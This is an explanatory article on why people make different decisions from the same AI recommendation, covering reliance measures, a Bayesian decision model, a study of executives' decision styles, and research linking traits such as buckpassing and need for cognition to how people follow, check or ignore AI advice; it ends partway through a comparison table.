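# Why People Make Different Decisions from the Same AI Recommendation

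## What happens between an AI recommendation and a person's decision?

An AI recommendation, or AI advice, is a prediction, score or suggested choice that an AI system gives to a person who makes the final decision. A radiologist may see a program's estimate of the chance that a chest X-ray shows disease. A judge may see a score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, and a small-business owner may ask a chatbot whether to open a second shop. Researchers call this arrangement a human-in-the-loop system, meaning that a person can accept, change or reject what the AI proposes.

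Organisations have an AI recommend and a person decide partly to keep a person in control and partly in the hope that the two together will do better than either alone. That hope often fails. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) cites many studies in which people with AI advice did worse than the AI alone. Two people can also read the same recommendation about the same case and choose differently, and their choices alone do not reveal why. One of them may have doubted the AI, had information it lacked, or believed it entirely and still thought the risk too great.

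### The usual experiment

Much of the evidence comes from the judge-advisor system, a research design that psychologists first used to study advice between people. A "judge" facing a decision receives an opinion from an "advisor" and chooses what to do with it. Studies with an AI as the advisor surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

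*Do People Rely on ChatGPT More than Their Peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024) reports an experiment in which 87 students in Osaka read 30 news articles. People had written some of the articles, a language model had written others, and the rest began with human writing and continued with machine text. After reading each article, students estimated what percentage of it a person had written. They then saw another estimate, which came from ChatGPT for some students and from a fellow participant for others, and gave a second estimate of their own. The experimenters paid students for the accuracy of one estimate chosen at random from all 60, so students had equal reason to be careful with their first and second estimates.

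Researchers need that first estimate to tell whether the advice changed anyone's decision. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how well people use AI advice, and 20 of them had people decide before they saw it. Twenty of the 22 also recruited lay people or online workers, often for tasks in which they had no expertise and little at stake, so the results may not apply to a hospital or a boardroom.

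The advice can also come first. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier studies which found that people who saw the AI's answer at the start decided faster and felt more confident. People who had to give a provisional answer first were less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong, but experts who did so also used the advice less even when the AI was more accurate. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues (2022) compared the two orders among radiologists, partly to look for anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. To their surprise, asking for a provisional decision did not make the radiologists take longer.

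Asking people for a judgement before showing them the AI's advice probably affects their final decision. A person who has written down an answer may want to defend it, so this two-step design may understate how far they would follow advice shown from the start. One way to avoid this problem is to have each person judge the same case with and without the AI, far enough apart to forget it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this with one group of radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, leaving at least two weeks between readings.

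### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, how far a person's decision follows the AI recommendation. The two often go together, but not always. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person may have to rely on a system they distrust, or may report high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them.

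Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. Researchers have had trouble measuring either one. The most obvious measure is how often the final decision agrees with the AI, but it is a poor one because people can agree with the AI without relying on it. If a loan officer and an AI are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 68% of cases (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%) even if the officer never sees the AI's recommendation.

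For this reason, Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer when the two started with different answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls the same quantity the switch rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also holds that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the AI already agree, and it sorts the remaining cases by who was right.

| First decision | AI advice | Person keeps the first decision | Person switches to the advice |
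|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Under-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

In 10 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the researchers did not follow this scheme and compared only the advice with the final decision. That older scoring counts people as over-relying if they reached a wrong answer on their own, received the same answer from the AI and kept it, even though the advice may have changed nothing. Two studies can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

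Guo and colleagues raise a deeper objection, that all such scoring relies on hindsight. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them. Someone who cannot tell the good advice from the bad should follow it every time and will be right 70 times. A person who instead follows it 90 times, more or less at random, will be right about 66 times. Of her 34 errors, 27 come from following bad advice and only 7 from rejecting good advice, so counting errors would make over-reliance look like her main problem. Yet she would do better by following the AI more, and a trainer who used the error count to teach her to be more sceptical would make her results worse.

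They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, and split the shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Somebody who follows the AI in exactly the 70 of those 100 disagreements where it is right makes no mistakes, while somebody who follows it in 70 chosen at random is right about 58 times. Both follow the AI equally often, so the difference between them is all discrimination loss, provided that the cases contain clues a person could use to tell when the AI is right.

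### How far a person moves

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure reliance by degree. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person covers after seeing it:

weight of advice = (second estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A manager expects to sell 100 units next month, sees an AI forecast of 140 and revises her figure to 110. She has moved 10 of the 40 units toward the forecast, so she gave the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means she kept her original figure, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. In the main experiment by Fu and Hanaki, the average weight was 0.592 for advice from ChatGPT and 0.326 for advice from fellow students.

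The measure is undefined when a person's first estimate already equals the advice. Fu and Hanaki lost 116 of their 2,610 observations for this reason. When the estimate and the advice are merely close, a small adjustment can produce a very large weight. Averages also hide differences between people. A mean of 0.5 could come from a group in which everyone moves halfway toward the advice, or from one in which half the people copy the AI and the other half disregard it.

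Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, conclude that people first decide whether to use advice at all (activation) and then how much to let it change their answer (integration). They asked online participants to judge, for example, which city a photograph showed or whether a comment was sarcastic. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told it came from an AI and others that it came from people. Depending on the task, only between 34% and 54.5% of answers changed by more than a trivial amount. The supposed source affected how often people used the advice, but those who used it changed their answers in much the same way whether they thought it came from an AI or from people.

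Fu and Hanaki later applied the same division to their own data and found that one factor can have opposite effects on the two stages, which a single average would not separate. Students were more likely to respond to advice that was far from their first estimate, but they moved a smaller fraction of the way toward it.

Two widely used terms describe how people tend to respond to algorithmic advice. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore described the opposite, "algorithm appreciation", in people who gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Neither is a fixed human trait. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that participants in three tasks made more use of advice presented as coming from an AI, while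 those in a fourth, spotting sarcasm, made more use of advice presented as coming from people. Sarcasm was also the only task at which most participants expected people to beat an AI.

### A model for yes-or-no decisions

Weight of advice suits forecasts and prices, but many decisions are yes or no, such as whether to treat a patient or make an investment. In these cases, a person's choice depends on what they believed beforehand, how much the advice changed that belief, and how sure they need to be before acting. Agarwal and colleagues separate these three factors with a model adapted from the economist David Grether, who used it in 1980 and 1992 to describe how people depart from the rules of probability.

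The model works with odds rather than percentages. Odds of 1 mean an even chance, and odds of 4 (four to one) mean an 80% chance. The strength of an AI signal is its likelihood ratio: how many times more often the AI gives that signal when the true answer is yes than when it is no. If a program recommends 60% of the investments that would succeed and 15% of those that would fail, its recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, then tells a person to multiply their own odds by 4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and the model puts a weight, b, on the AI's part:

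final log-odds = own log-odds + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI signal)

When b = 1, the person gives the signal the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. When b is below 1, they give it too little weight relative to their own information, and when b is above 1, they give it too much. Agarwal and colleagues call the first automation neglect and the second automation bias. (Their full equation also includes a weight on the person's own log-odds, which is set to 1 here. For their radiologists, that weight was 0.88 and b was only 0.26, with considerable variation between radiologists.) A low b doesn't explain why the person underweights the signal. They may be bad at combining probabilities or have a poor opinion of the AI, and the model can't distinguish between these explanations.

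A belief is not yet a decision. The person acts if

final odds > c, where c = cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

A false alarm here is acting when one should not have, and a miss is failing to act when one should have. The rule follows from comparing expected losses. If p is the chance that the answer is yes, the expected loss from acting is (1 − p) × the loss from a false alarm, and the expected loss from holding back is p × the loss from a miss. Acting has the lower expected loss exactly when the odds, p ÷ (1 − p), exceed the decision threshold c, which is the loss from a false alarm divided by the loss from a miss. A person for whom a bad investment hurts twice as much as a missed opportunity has c = 2 and needs a chance of success above 67%. For the radiologists, the median estimate of c was about one half, so they would recommend treatment or follow-up once the chance of disease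 passed one third.

In this simple form, the model treats the person's own information and the AI's signal as independent once the true answer is fixed, but often they are not. If an investor and an AI have both studied the same sales figures, the AI's verdict is partly based on evidence she already has, and multiplying her odds by the full 4 would count the figures twice. Given what she already knows, the right ratio might be only 1.5. Agarwal and colleagues call this mistake signal dependence neglect, and it matters because of a result they prove about b. A person who only underweights the AI can never decide worse for having seen its advice, because their belief moves in the right direction but stops short, and the correct calculation would also have produced any change of mind. Someone who overweights the AI can overshoot, and someone who overlooks the overlap can even move in the wrong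 direction.

### Four people and one signal

Suppose an AI system recommends an investment to four people, and the recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 4. The people differ as follows.

| Person | Own odds | b | c | Final odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Invests |
| Ben | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 1.41 | Declines |
| Chloe | 1 to 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Declines |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 | Declines |

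Ana starts at even odds and gives the signal its full weight, which raises her odds to 4. Her threshold is 2, so she invests. Ben differs from her only in the weight he gives the signal. With b at 0.25, it multiplies his odds by the fourth root of 4, about 1.41, which leaves him below the threshold. Chloe gives the signal as much weight as Ana does, but she starts at odds of one to four, so it brings her only to even odds. Dev reaches the same odds as Ana but declines because a failed investment would hurt him five times as much as a missed one. He therefore requires an 83% chance of success, slightly more than the 80% he estimates.

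The decisions alone would show one acceptance and three refusals. If the investment succeeded, the usual scoring would attribute all three refusals to under-reliance, which would be misleading in Dev's case because there is nothing wrong with how he uses the AI. Asking each person for a probability before and after the advice would distinguish the three refusals. Ben would go from 50% to 59%, Chloe from 20% to 50%, and Dev from 50% to 80%. Agarwal and colleagues similarly asked each radiologist for a probability as well as a recommendation, which let them estimate b and c separately.

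The causes matter because they need different remedies. Ben would currently invest only on a signal with a likelihood ratio above 16, but he might change his mind if he saw how the AI's past recommendations had turned out. This assumes that the ratio of 4 is accurate. If the developers tested the system in a different market, his caution could be justified.

It makes sense to ask Chloe what she knows. She may have heard that a competitor is about to open across the road, which isn't in the AI's data. If so, her decision may be the best of the four, and her colleagues should hear about the competitor. Or she may be gloomy after a recent failure, in which case figures on how similar ventures have done would help her more than reassurance about the AI.

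Dev's threshold is worth examining, but he needs no information about the AI. If a loss would close his firm, a c of 5 may be reasonable. If he is an employee who fears blame for a loss his company could easily absorb, his employer could change how it holds him accountable. Training him to trust the AI more would get him to invest only if it pushed his b above 1, which would mean he trusted the AI too much.

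### Where psychological traits could enter

Differences in personality and habit could affect these decisions in several ways, which the model helps to separate. One is through attention. The equation assumes that the person has read the advice, but in many real settings people can choose whether to look. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) let 810 online participants choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict on statements about food. Those with a stronger habit of leaving decisions to others were more likely to ask for the verdict and spent less time on the explanation behind it. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, might spend more time on explanations.

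A trait could also affect b, the weight a person gives advice after taking it in. Self-confidence and a general readiness to trust machines are obvious candidates. In the data, a very low b looks just like inattention, because people who never open the advice and people who read and dismiss it both keep their first answer. Only a record of what people opened and how long they spent on it can distinguish the two groups.

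The last route is through the threshold, c. Fear of losses or blame would raise it for a risky investment but could lower it for a medical test, where the mistake people fear is missing a disease. An anxious person might therefore reject the AI's advice to invest but accept its advice to test, without changing their opinion of the AI.

A trait may well affect a decision in more than one way at once. A careful person might read the advice more thoroughly and, having found its weak points, give it less weight. If a study recorded only how often people followed the AI, these two effects could cancel out, and the researchers would find no link between the trait and reliance even though the trait had affected both how people read the advice and how much weight they gave it.

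## Do executives with different decision styles act differently on the same AI advice?

Decision-making style, a person's habitual way of approaching choices, is one trait that could affect how people use AI advice. In October 2021, Philip Meissner and Christoph Keding of ESCP Business School in Berlin reported that executives with different styles would invest quite different amounts based on the same AI recommendation. Their article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, is unusual among studies of AI advice because it draws on senior executives.

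Meissner and Keding asked 140 senior executives in the United States to decide whether to invest in a new technology that might open up business opportunities. They told every executive that an AI system for evaluating such opportunities had recommended investing. Each executive then stated how likely they were to invest, how much money they would commit if they did, and how much input they wanted from AI. The decision was hypothetical, according to CIO Dive, a trade publication that interviewed both researchers. The executives were only told of the AI system's supposed recommendation and did not use the system themselves.

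Given the same AI advice, executives with one decision style invested up to 18% more in the technology, on average, than those with another.

### The styles and the questionnaire behind them

The article describes four decision styles. Rational decision-makers assess a problem in a structured and logical way, intuitive-spontaneous ones go by emotion and decide on the spur of the moment, dependent ones look to others for help, and avoidant ones postpone decisions. These descriptions come from research on the General Decision Making Style questionnaire (GDMS), which Scott and Bruce published in 1995. Respondents rate 25 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The UBC Sauder business school's guide to the questionnaire, *General Decision Making Style (GDMS)*, gives a sample statement for each style.

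| Style | Sample statement |
|---|---|
| Rational | I make decisions in a logical and systematic way. |
| Intuitive | When I make decisions, I tend to rely on my intuition. |
| Spontaneous | I generally make snap decisions. |
| Dependent | I rarely make important decisions without consulting other people. |
| Avoidant | I avoid making important decisions until the pressure is on. |

The table has five styles because the questionnaire does. Scott and Bruce set out to measure four, but found a fifth, the spontaneous style, when they analysed which statements people tended to answer alike. Meissner and Keding use four styles, but the source they cite for them, Spicer and Sadler‐Smith's *An examination of the general decision making style questionnaire* (2005), also supports five. Spicer and Sadler‐Smith gave the GDMS to business undergraduates at two British universities and found that five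 styles fitted the answers of both groups.

Combining the intuitive and spontaneous styles may hide a difference between them. In 2007, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and colleagues compared people's GDMS scores with their results on a test of decision-making competence. According to UBC Sauder, the spontaneous style had a correlation of −0.29 with competence, on a scale from −1 to 1, while the intuitive style had no significant correlation. An intuitive person with a strong hunch might ignore an AI recommendation, while a spontaneous person who just wants the decision over with might accept it at once, and these opposite responses could cancel out in a combined group.

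The questionnaire also relies on people describing themselves accurately. In Peter Thunholm's 2004 study of military officers, those who rated themselves as more rational tended to score higher on a scale measuring the wish to make a good impression. The correlation was only 0.20, but executives may have at least as much reason as officers to present themselves as logical.

Meissner and Keding do not say in the article how they measured the executives' styles or divided them into groups. Any such division loses information, because the GDMS gives each person a score on every style. An executive who averages 4.2 on the rational statements and 4.1 on the intuitive ones would count as rational, although her scores are nearly equal. Bedwell (2025), in *Decision-Making Styles and Models of Decision-Making*, notes that people can have a primary and a secondary style, and can switch styles. The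 combination of styles can also matter. In a 2004 study of pharmaceutical staff who had recently changed jobs, Romila Singh and Jeffrey Greenhaus found that a rational approach was associated with a better fit between person and job, and that the association was stronger in people who also relied on intuition.

### Skeptics, interactors and delegators

Meissner and Keding propose from their results that executives fall into three types. Skeptics do not follow the AI's recommendation. They are analytical, want to understand the details before they commit, and see the AI as a black box. Meissner and Keding think that skeptics can have an illusion of control, which leads them to overrate their own judgement and underrate the AI's. Interactors treat the AI as one source among several and are willing to act on its recommendation. Delegators largely hand the decision over to the AI, which speeds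 it up and can break a deadlock, but they may also use the AI to protect themselves from blame.

The three types correspond only loosely to the four styles. Rational executives seemed reluctant to give up autonomy, so they most clearly fit the skeptics, while avoidant executives were happy to delegate. The article's text does not assign the dependent or intuitive-spontaneous styles to a type. It says only that "others" welcomed the AI's recommendations and were also confident deciding without it, which best fits the interactors.

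In the previous section's model, skeptics give the AI's signal a low weight, b. Delegators need not have an especially high b, because the authors explain delegation largely by who bears the risk. Dev, for instance, declined only because his decision threshold was 5. If he could blame the AI for a failure, his threshold might fall to 2, the same as Ana's, and he would invest without changing his opinion of the technology or the AI.

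Meissner and Keding warn that this shift of responsibility could lead to unjustified risks. It might also correct excessive caution in managers who turn down investments that their shareholders would want. Whether delegation does harm depends on how the manager's threshold compares with the company's, and the study did not measure either.

The questions the article describes also didn't cover motives. An executive who says he wants a lot of AI input may fear blame, but he may also be short of time or believe the AI is better at the task. Mei and colleagues provide some indirect support for the delegator type, since online participants who tended to leave decisions to others also reported relying more on AI. But they were separating food facts from myths, and their careers were not at stake.

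The claim that skeptics underrate the AI is harder to support. It would require evidence that the AI was better than they thought, but the investment was hypothetical, so there was no outcome to check the advice against. The executives also gave no estimate before hearing the recommendation, so a skeptic who declined may, like Chloe, have taken the AI seriously but started with a low opinion of the investment.

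### Does style change the response to AI?

The article describes no comparison group that considered the same investment without AI advice. This is the study's most serious weakness, because people with some decision styles may invest more than others regardless of who advises them. Suppose that rational executives would invest $10 million on average after the AI's recommendation and avoidant ones $11.8 million. (These two styles are only an example, because the article's text does not specify which styles differed most.) At least three explanations would fit this difference, as illustrated by the invented figures below, in millions of dollars.

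| Explanation | Rational, no advice | Avoidant, no advice | Rational, AI advice | Avoidant, AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI affects both styles equally | 9.0 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| The AI affects only avoidant executives | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 11.8 |
| The AI affects only rational executives | 8.0 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.8 |

A study in which everyone receives the AI's advice produces only the data in the last two columns, which are the same in every row. If the bottom row were true, the AI would have influenced only the supposed skeptics.

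Keding's comments fit the top row best. In a press release, MIT Sloan Management Review (2021) quoted him as saying that "the same behavioral patterns remain relevant whether or not AI is involved". ESCP Business School also reported him as saying that people don't change their decision-making styles when AI enters the process. If he is right, executives' styles would help predict how much they invest with or without AI, and the 18% difference may have little to do with how people respond to algorithms. A company would still have reason to care, since its spending would depend on who was in charge. But teaching its executives about their biases towards AI, as the authors recommend, would not remove the difference.

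The executives' answers about how much AI input they wanted are better evidence of how they respond to AI itself, because that question was about the AI, not the investment. But a rational executive who dislikes giving up autonomy to a machine might dislike giving it up to a consultant just as much. Testing this would have required telling some of the executives that the same recommendation came from a person.

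The 18% figure should also be treated with caution. "Up to" means that it is the largest difference found between any two styles, so the other differences may have been much smaller. Four groups make six pairs, and the largest of six differences can look impressive by chance. Suppose each group had 35 executives, and the amounts within each group had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) equal to half the average. Even if style made no difference, the highest group average would typically exceed the lowest by about 17% of the overall average. The actual spread may have been smaller, which would make the 18% more convincing, but the article's text doesn't give the spread, group sizes or margin of error.

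The 18% may also leave out executives who would not invest, because the researchers asked how much executives would commit if they chose to invest. In that case, it describes only people already willing to follow the recommendation, and the full difference between styles could be larger or smaller. Executives also can't be randomly assigned a style, so the difference might be caused by something that tends to accompany style, such as age, industry or experience with technology.

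### The R&D experiment

In another experiment, Keding and Meissner (2021) compared AI advice with human advice. *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes* describes how they gave 150 senior executives a written scenario about investing in research and development. AI advice had a positive effect on the executives' choices, and they thought more highly of decisions made with it. Keding and Meissner attribute this to the executives trusting the AI more than a human advisor and assuming that a process involving AI was more structured.

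That second belief is about the decision process, not the advice. An executive could feel that consulting the AI made the decision more rigorous without having a view on whether the AI was right. That feeling could also make the decision easier to defend to a board, much as the insurance motive would for a delegator.

The paper calls the result over-reliance, but the investment was hypothetical, so no outcome could show that the advice was wrong. Preferring an AI's advice to a person's would be a mistake only if the executives had no good reason to think the AI was the better judge.

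We can learn little about individual differences from the experiment because it reports an average effect, which could hide opposite responses among executives. Comparing the effect across decision styles would help reveal these differences, but it would require many more people. Dividing 150 executives between two kinds of advice and four styles would leave an average of fewer than 20 in each group.

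Still, the result affects how to interpret the three types. If executives on average trust an AI more than a human advisor, skeptics may be a minority, or they may resist advice from anyone but resist it slightly less when it comes from a machine. Neither possibility fits the description of skeptics as analytical managers who particularly distrust black boxes.

*Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* suggests that skepticism also depends on whether the AI advises for or against investing. In that study, AI advice to invest had no significant effect on how experts evaluated investments. The experts believed that a sound recommendation to invest required tacit knowledge, the kind that people gain from experience and can't easily put into words, and that an AI could not use it effectively. The advice prompted them to examine the investment using their own tacit knowledge, and they often came to a different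 view. When the advice came from a person, experts did not show the same difference in how they responded to advice for and against investing. Meissner and Keding's AI always recommended investing, so an executive who looked like a skeptic in their study might have readily accepted its advice not to invest.

### Research with managers since 2021

No replication of the study of 140 executives seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although one may exist. Several newer studies have asked managers about AI advice, but they examine other possible reasons why managers differ.

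*Reliance on AI in Augmented Strategic Decision-Making* (2026) used a written scenario with 172 managers in seven countries. Managers relied more on AI in "tighter" cultures, where people absorb strict norms and rules from those above them. In those cultures, a government endorsement of AI increased reliance further. The finding is tentative because the study averaged only about 25 managers per country, and the countries differ in many ways besides cultural tightness. Still, some of what looks like personal style may reflect the norms around a manager, a possibility that a study confined to the United States could not raise.

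*Trust and AI weight* (2025) uses trust as the main explanation for how much weight managers would give AI. It surveyed 111 managers about recruiting staff and another 210 about evaluating their performance. In the recruitment survey, managers who trusted AI more said it should have more weight in the decision, partly because they were more willing to work with it. In the performance survey, trust made less difference to that willingness when managers thought of the AI as having free will. Managers were stating preferences about imagined situations, and those who had just expressed trust in AI may have wanted to sound consistent when asked how much weight it should have. The paper also cites earlier research by Haesevoets and colleagues, in which managers said they would accept giving an AI about 30% of the weight in a decision, though an actual recommendation may influence them by a different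 amount.

Two projects could eventually provide better evidence. The University of Zurich's *The Role of AI and Human–AI Ensembles in Strategic Decision Making* describes field experiments on several kinds of AI system, including some tailored to people's information-processing styles. Researchers have also registered a randomised trial in the AEA RCT Registry. They aim to recruit at least 200 people with formal leadership responsibility and give each of them three short management cases. One group answers each case alone, then sees AI advice and may revise the answer. The other group does this only for the third case and answers the first two without AI.

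This design includes a first answer from each person and a group working without AI, both of which Meissner and Keding's study lacked. Recruiting leaders has been difficult. By 15 August 2026, only 94 people in the target group had responded, and the researchers extended the deadline to 1 September. Their registered summary does not mention decision-making styles.

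## Which psychological traits predict who follows, checks or ignores AI advice?

The study of 140 executives recorded only what they said they would do. Other researchers have recorded whether people open an AI's answer, how long they read it and whether they adopt it, then compared those actions with their scores on psychological questionnaires. They have found several links, but most are weak and some appear in one experiment but not another.

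### Leaving decisions to others

Mei and colleagues registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They measured three decision-making patterns with the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire, which is based on work by Irving Janis and Leon Mann on how people cope with the stress of deciding. Vigilance means searching thoroughly for information before choosing, hypervigilance means rushing anxiously into a choice, and buckpassing means avoiding decisions or leaving them to someone else, as in the statement "I prefer that people who are better informed decide for me." Scores range from 0 to 12 for vigilance and buckpassing, and from 0 to 10 for hypervigilance.

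Each participant in their food experiment judged 10 statements and could click once to see ChatGPT's verdict and again to see its explanation. The researchers had generated these texts in July 2023, so everyone who opened the answer to a given statement saw the same words. Four of each participant's 10 AI answers were wrong, and the instructions warned that the AI might make mistakes.

On average, people opened the AI's verdict for 30% of the statements. High buckpassers, whose scores were more than one standard deviation above the average, opened it for 33%, and low buckpassers for 25%. Each extra point of buckpassing raised the estimated odds of opening a verdict by about 6%. This estimate fell to 5% when the researchers adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, and it then narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05).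 Vigilance and hypervigilance made no detectable difference to how often people looked.

Vigilance did predict how long people spent reading. Among those who opened an explanation, each additional point of vigilance went with 0.53 more seconds before answering, and each additional point of buckpassing with 0.40 fewer. Someone six points higher in buckpassing would therefore answer about 2.4 seconds sooner, which is about a sixth of the 14-second average.

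At the end, participants rated how much they had relied on the AI. Each additional point of buckpassing raised the odds of a higher rating by 9%, and 20% of high buckpassers said they had relied on the AI most or all of the time, compared with 12% of low buckpassers. These ratings are self-reports, and people who habitually leave decisions to others may also be more willing to report relying on the AI. The researchers did not ask participants for their own answers before showing them the AI's verdict, so they could not tell how often it changed people's minds.

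The study also does not show that buckpassers made more errors. High buckpassers judged 68% of the statements correctly and low buckpassers 71%, a difference that could easily be chance. Opening the AI's verdicts more often would also have had little effect on accuracy in this experiment. When the AI was wrong, people who opened its verdict were right 23% of the time, compared with 57% for people who did not. When the AI was right, the figures were 90% and 84%. Part of these gaps must come from people looking up the statements they found hardest. Even if the AI caused the gaps entirely, opening 8% more verdicts would have lowered high buckpassers' accuracy by less than one percentage point. If the AI had been right nine times in ten, opening those extra verdicts would have raised their accuracy slightly.

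### Need for cognition

Need for cognition is how much people enjoy effortful thinking, not how good they are at it. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced a scale to measure it in 1982. In short versions of the scale, people rate how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which people with higher scores were less likely to follow incorrect AI recommendations.

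In an experiment published in May 2026, need for cognition did not predict whether people asked AI for help, but a favourable attitude to AI did. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave 498 American adults four short tasks each, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist, and let them ask a chatbot for help. Each extra point on the 10-point attitude scale multiplied the odds of using AI by about 1.3 (β = 0.26 in log-odds, p < 0.001). Each extra point on the five-point scale for need for cognition multiplied the odds by about 0.93, a change too small to distinguish from none (β = −0.07, p = 0.50).

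The tasks may explain the null result. People who enjoy thinking are unlikely to enjoy sums like 27 + 56, so they may be as willing as anyone else to give them to a machine. In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues asked people to predict how long such tasks would take with and without help. The more people disliked thinking, the more time they expected help to save, by about five seconds for each point on the scale. (The paper's main text and appendix give this result opposite signs, but both describe it this way.) The estimate combines help from an AI with help from another person, so it doesn't show that these people expected more from AI in particular.

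### The cognitive surrender experiments

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used harder problems, adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each suggest an intuitive answer that is wrong. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

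In the first of three experiments, 359 people answered seven such questions. A third of them worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the intuitive wrong answer to others. Those with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Those working alone got 46% of the questions right. The others got 71% right when the chatbot was correct and 32% when it was not.

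Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using one's own intuition or reasoning. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes the use of AI as a third mode of human cognition, alongside intuition and deliberation. That claim is larger than the data require, and the 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot changed people's answers. Its wrong answers were the ones that intuition suggests, and people working alone got more than half of the questions wrong. Many of those who followed it would therefore have made the same mistake without it. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all questions. If the whole drop came from the 53% of questions on which people consulted it, then in about 27% of those consultations people gave a wrong answer when they would have been right on their own.

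After the questions, participants completed scales of trust in AI and need for cognition, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Shaw and Nave report odds ratios, the number that multiplies the odds for each standard deviation increase in a score. People with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less (odds ratio 0.65). If people with a given score consulted it on half of the questions, those who scored one standard deviation higher would consult it on about 39%. People with a higher need for cognition also did better when the chatbot was wrong (odds ratio 1.86). But among those who consulted it, need for cognition did not reliably predict who adopted its answers (p = 0.41).

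The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. The link between need for cognition and consulting the chatbot was weaker there and not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and the trait again did not predict who followed the chatbot's answers.

Shaw and Nave found a clearer link when they pooled the data from all 1,372 participants. For questions on which people had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they compared following its answer with rejecting it and finding the right one. Each additional standard deviation of need for cognition was associated with roughly half the odds of following the wrong answer (odds ratio 0.46). The association was slightly stronger for fluid intelligence (0.37). This comparison can't fully separate scrutiny from skill, because people had to solve the puzzle to count as having successfully rejected the wrong answer.

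### Advisers that are always wrong

People chose whether to ask the AI in both of those research programmes, but not in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend, and it argued for the correct one in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation, and others never did.

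In the last conversation of the third experiment, the model argued for the wrong answer to a question that the participant had answered confidently and correctly. A model that had been wrong every time still persuaded 48% of people who had received no feedback, compared with 21% of those who had received feedback.

Participants in the first three experiments also completed a 10-part scale of susceptibility to persuasion. Within each experiment, the scale was only weakly and inconsistently related to how often the adviser persuaded people. In the pooled data, the adviser's success rate fell by 3.9 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in need for cognition. The rate would therefore differ by about 8 points between two people two standard deviations apart, which is less than a third of the difference that feedback made.

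Of the 10 parts, only need for cognition had an association that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests, and only on one of two measures. The corrected p-value was 0.009 for how far people's confidence moved and 0.054 for whether they changed their answer. Because the analysis held constant whether the adviser was right, it shows that people with a high need for cognition were harder to persuade on average, but not whether they were better at telling good arguments from bad.

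### Why the findings on need for cognition conflict

Two other experiments also had conflicting results. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants made loan decisions with help from an AI and its explanations, and people with high and low need for cognition did not differ in accuracy or mental effort. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people with a higher need for cognition were less likely to let an AI assistant answer for them and performed better without it.

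| Study | Task and access to AI | Outcome | Association with higher need for cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Very easy tasks, optional AI | Using the AI | None found |
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning puzzles, optional AI | Consulting the AI | Less in experiment 1, unclear in experiment 2 |
| Shaw and Nave | Reasoning puzzles, optional AI | Following a wrong answer instead of solving the puzzle | Less, in pooled data |
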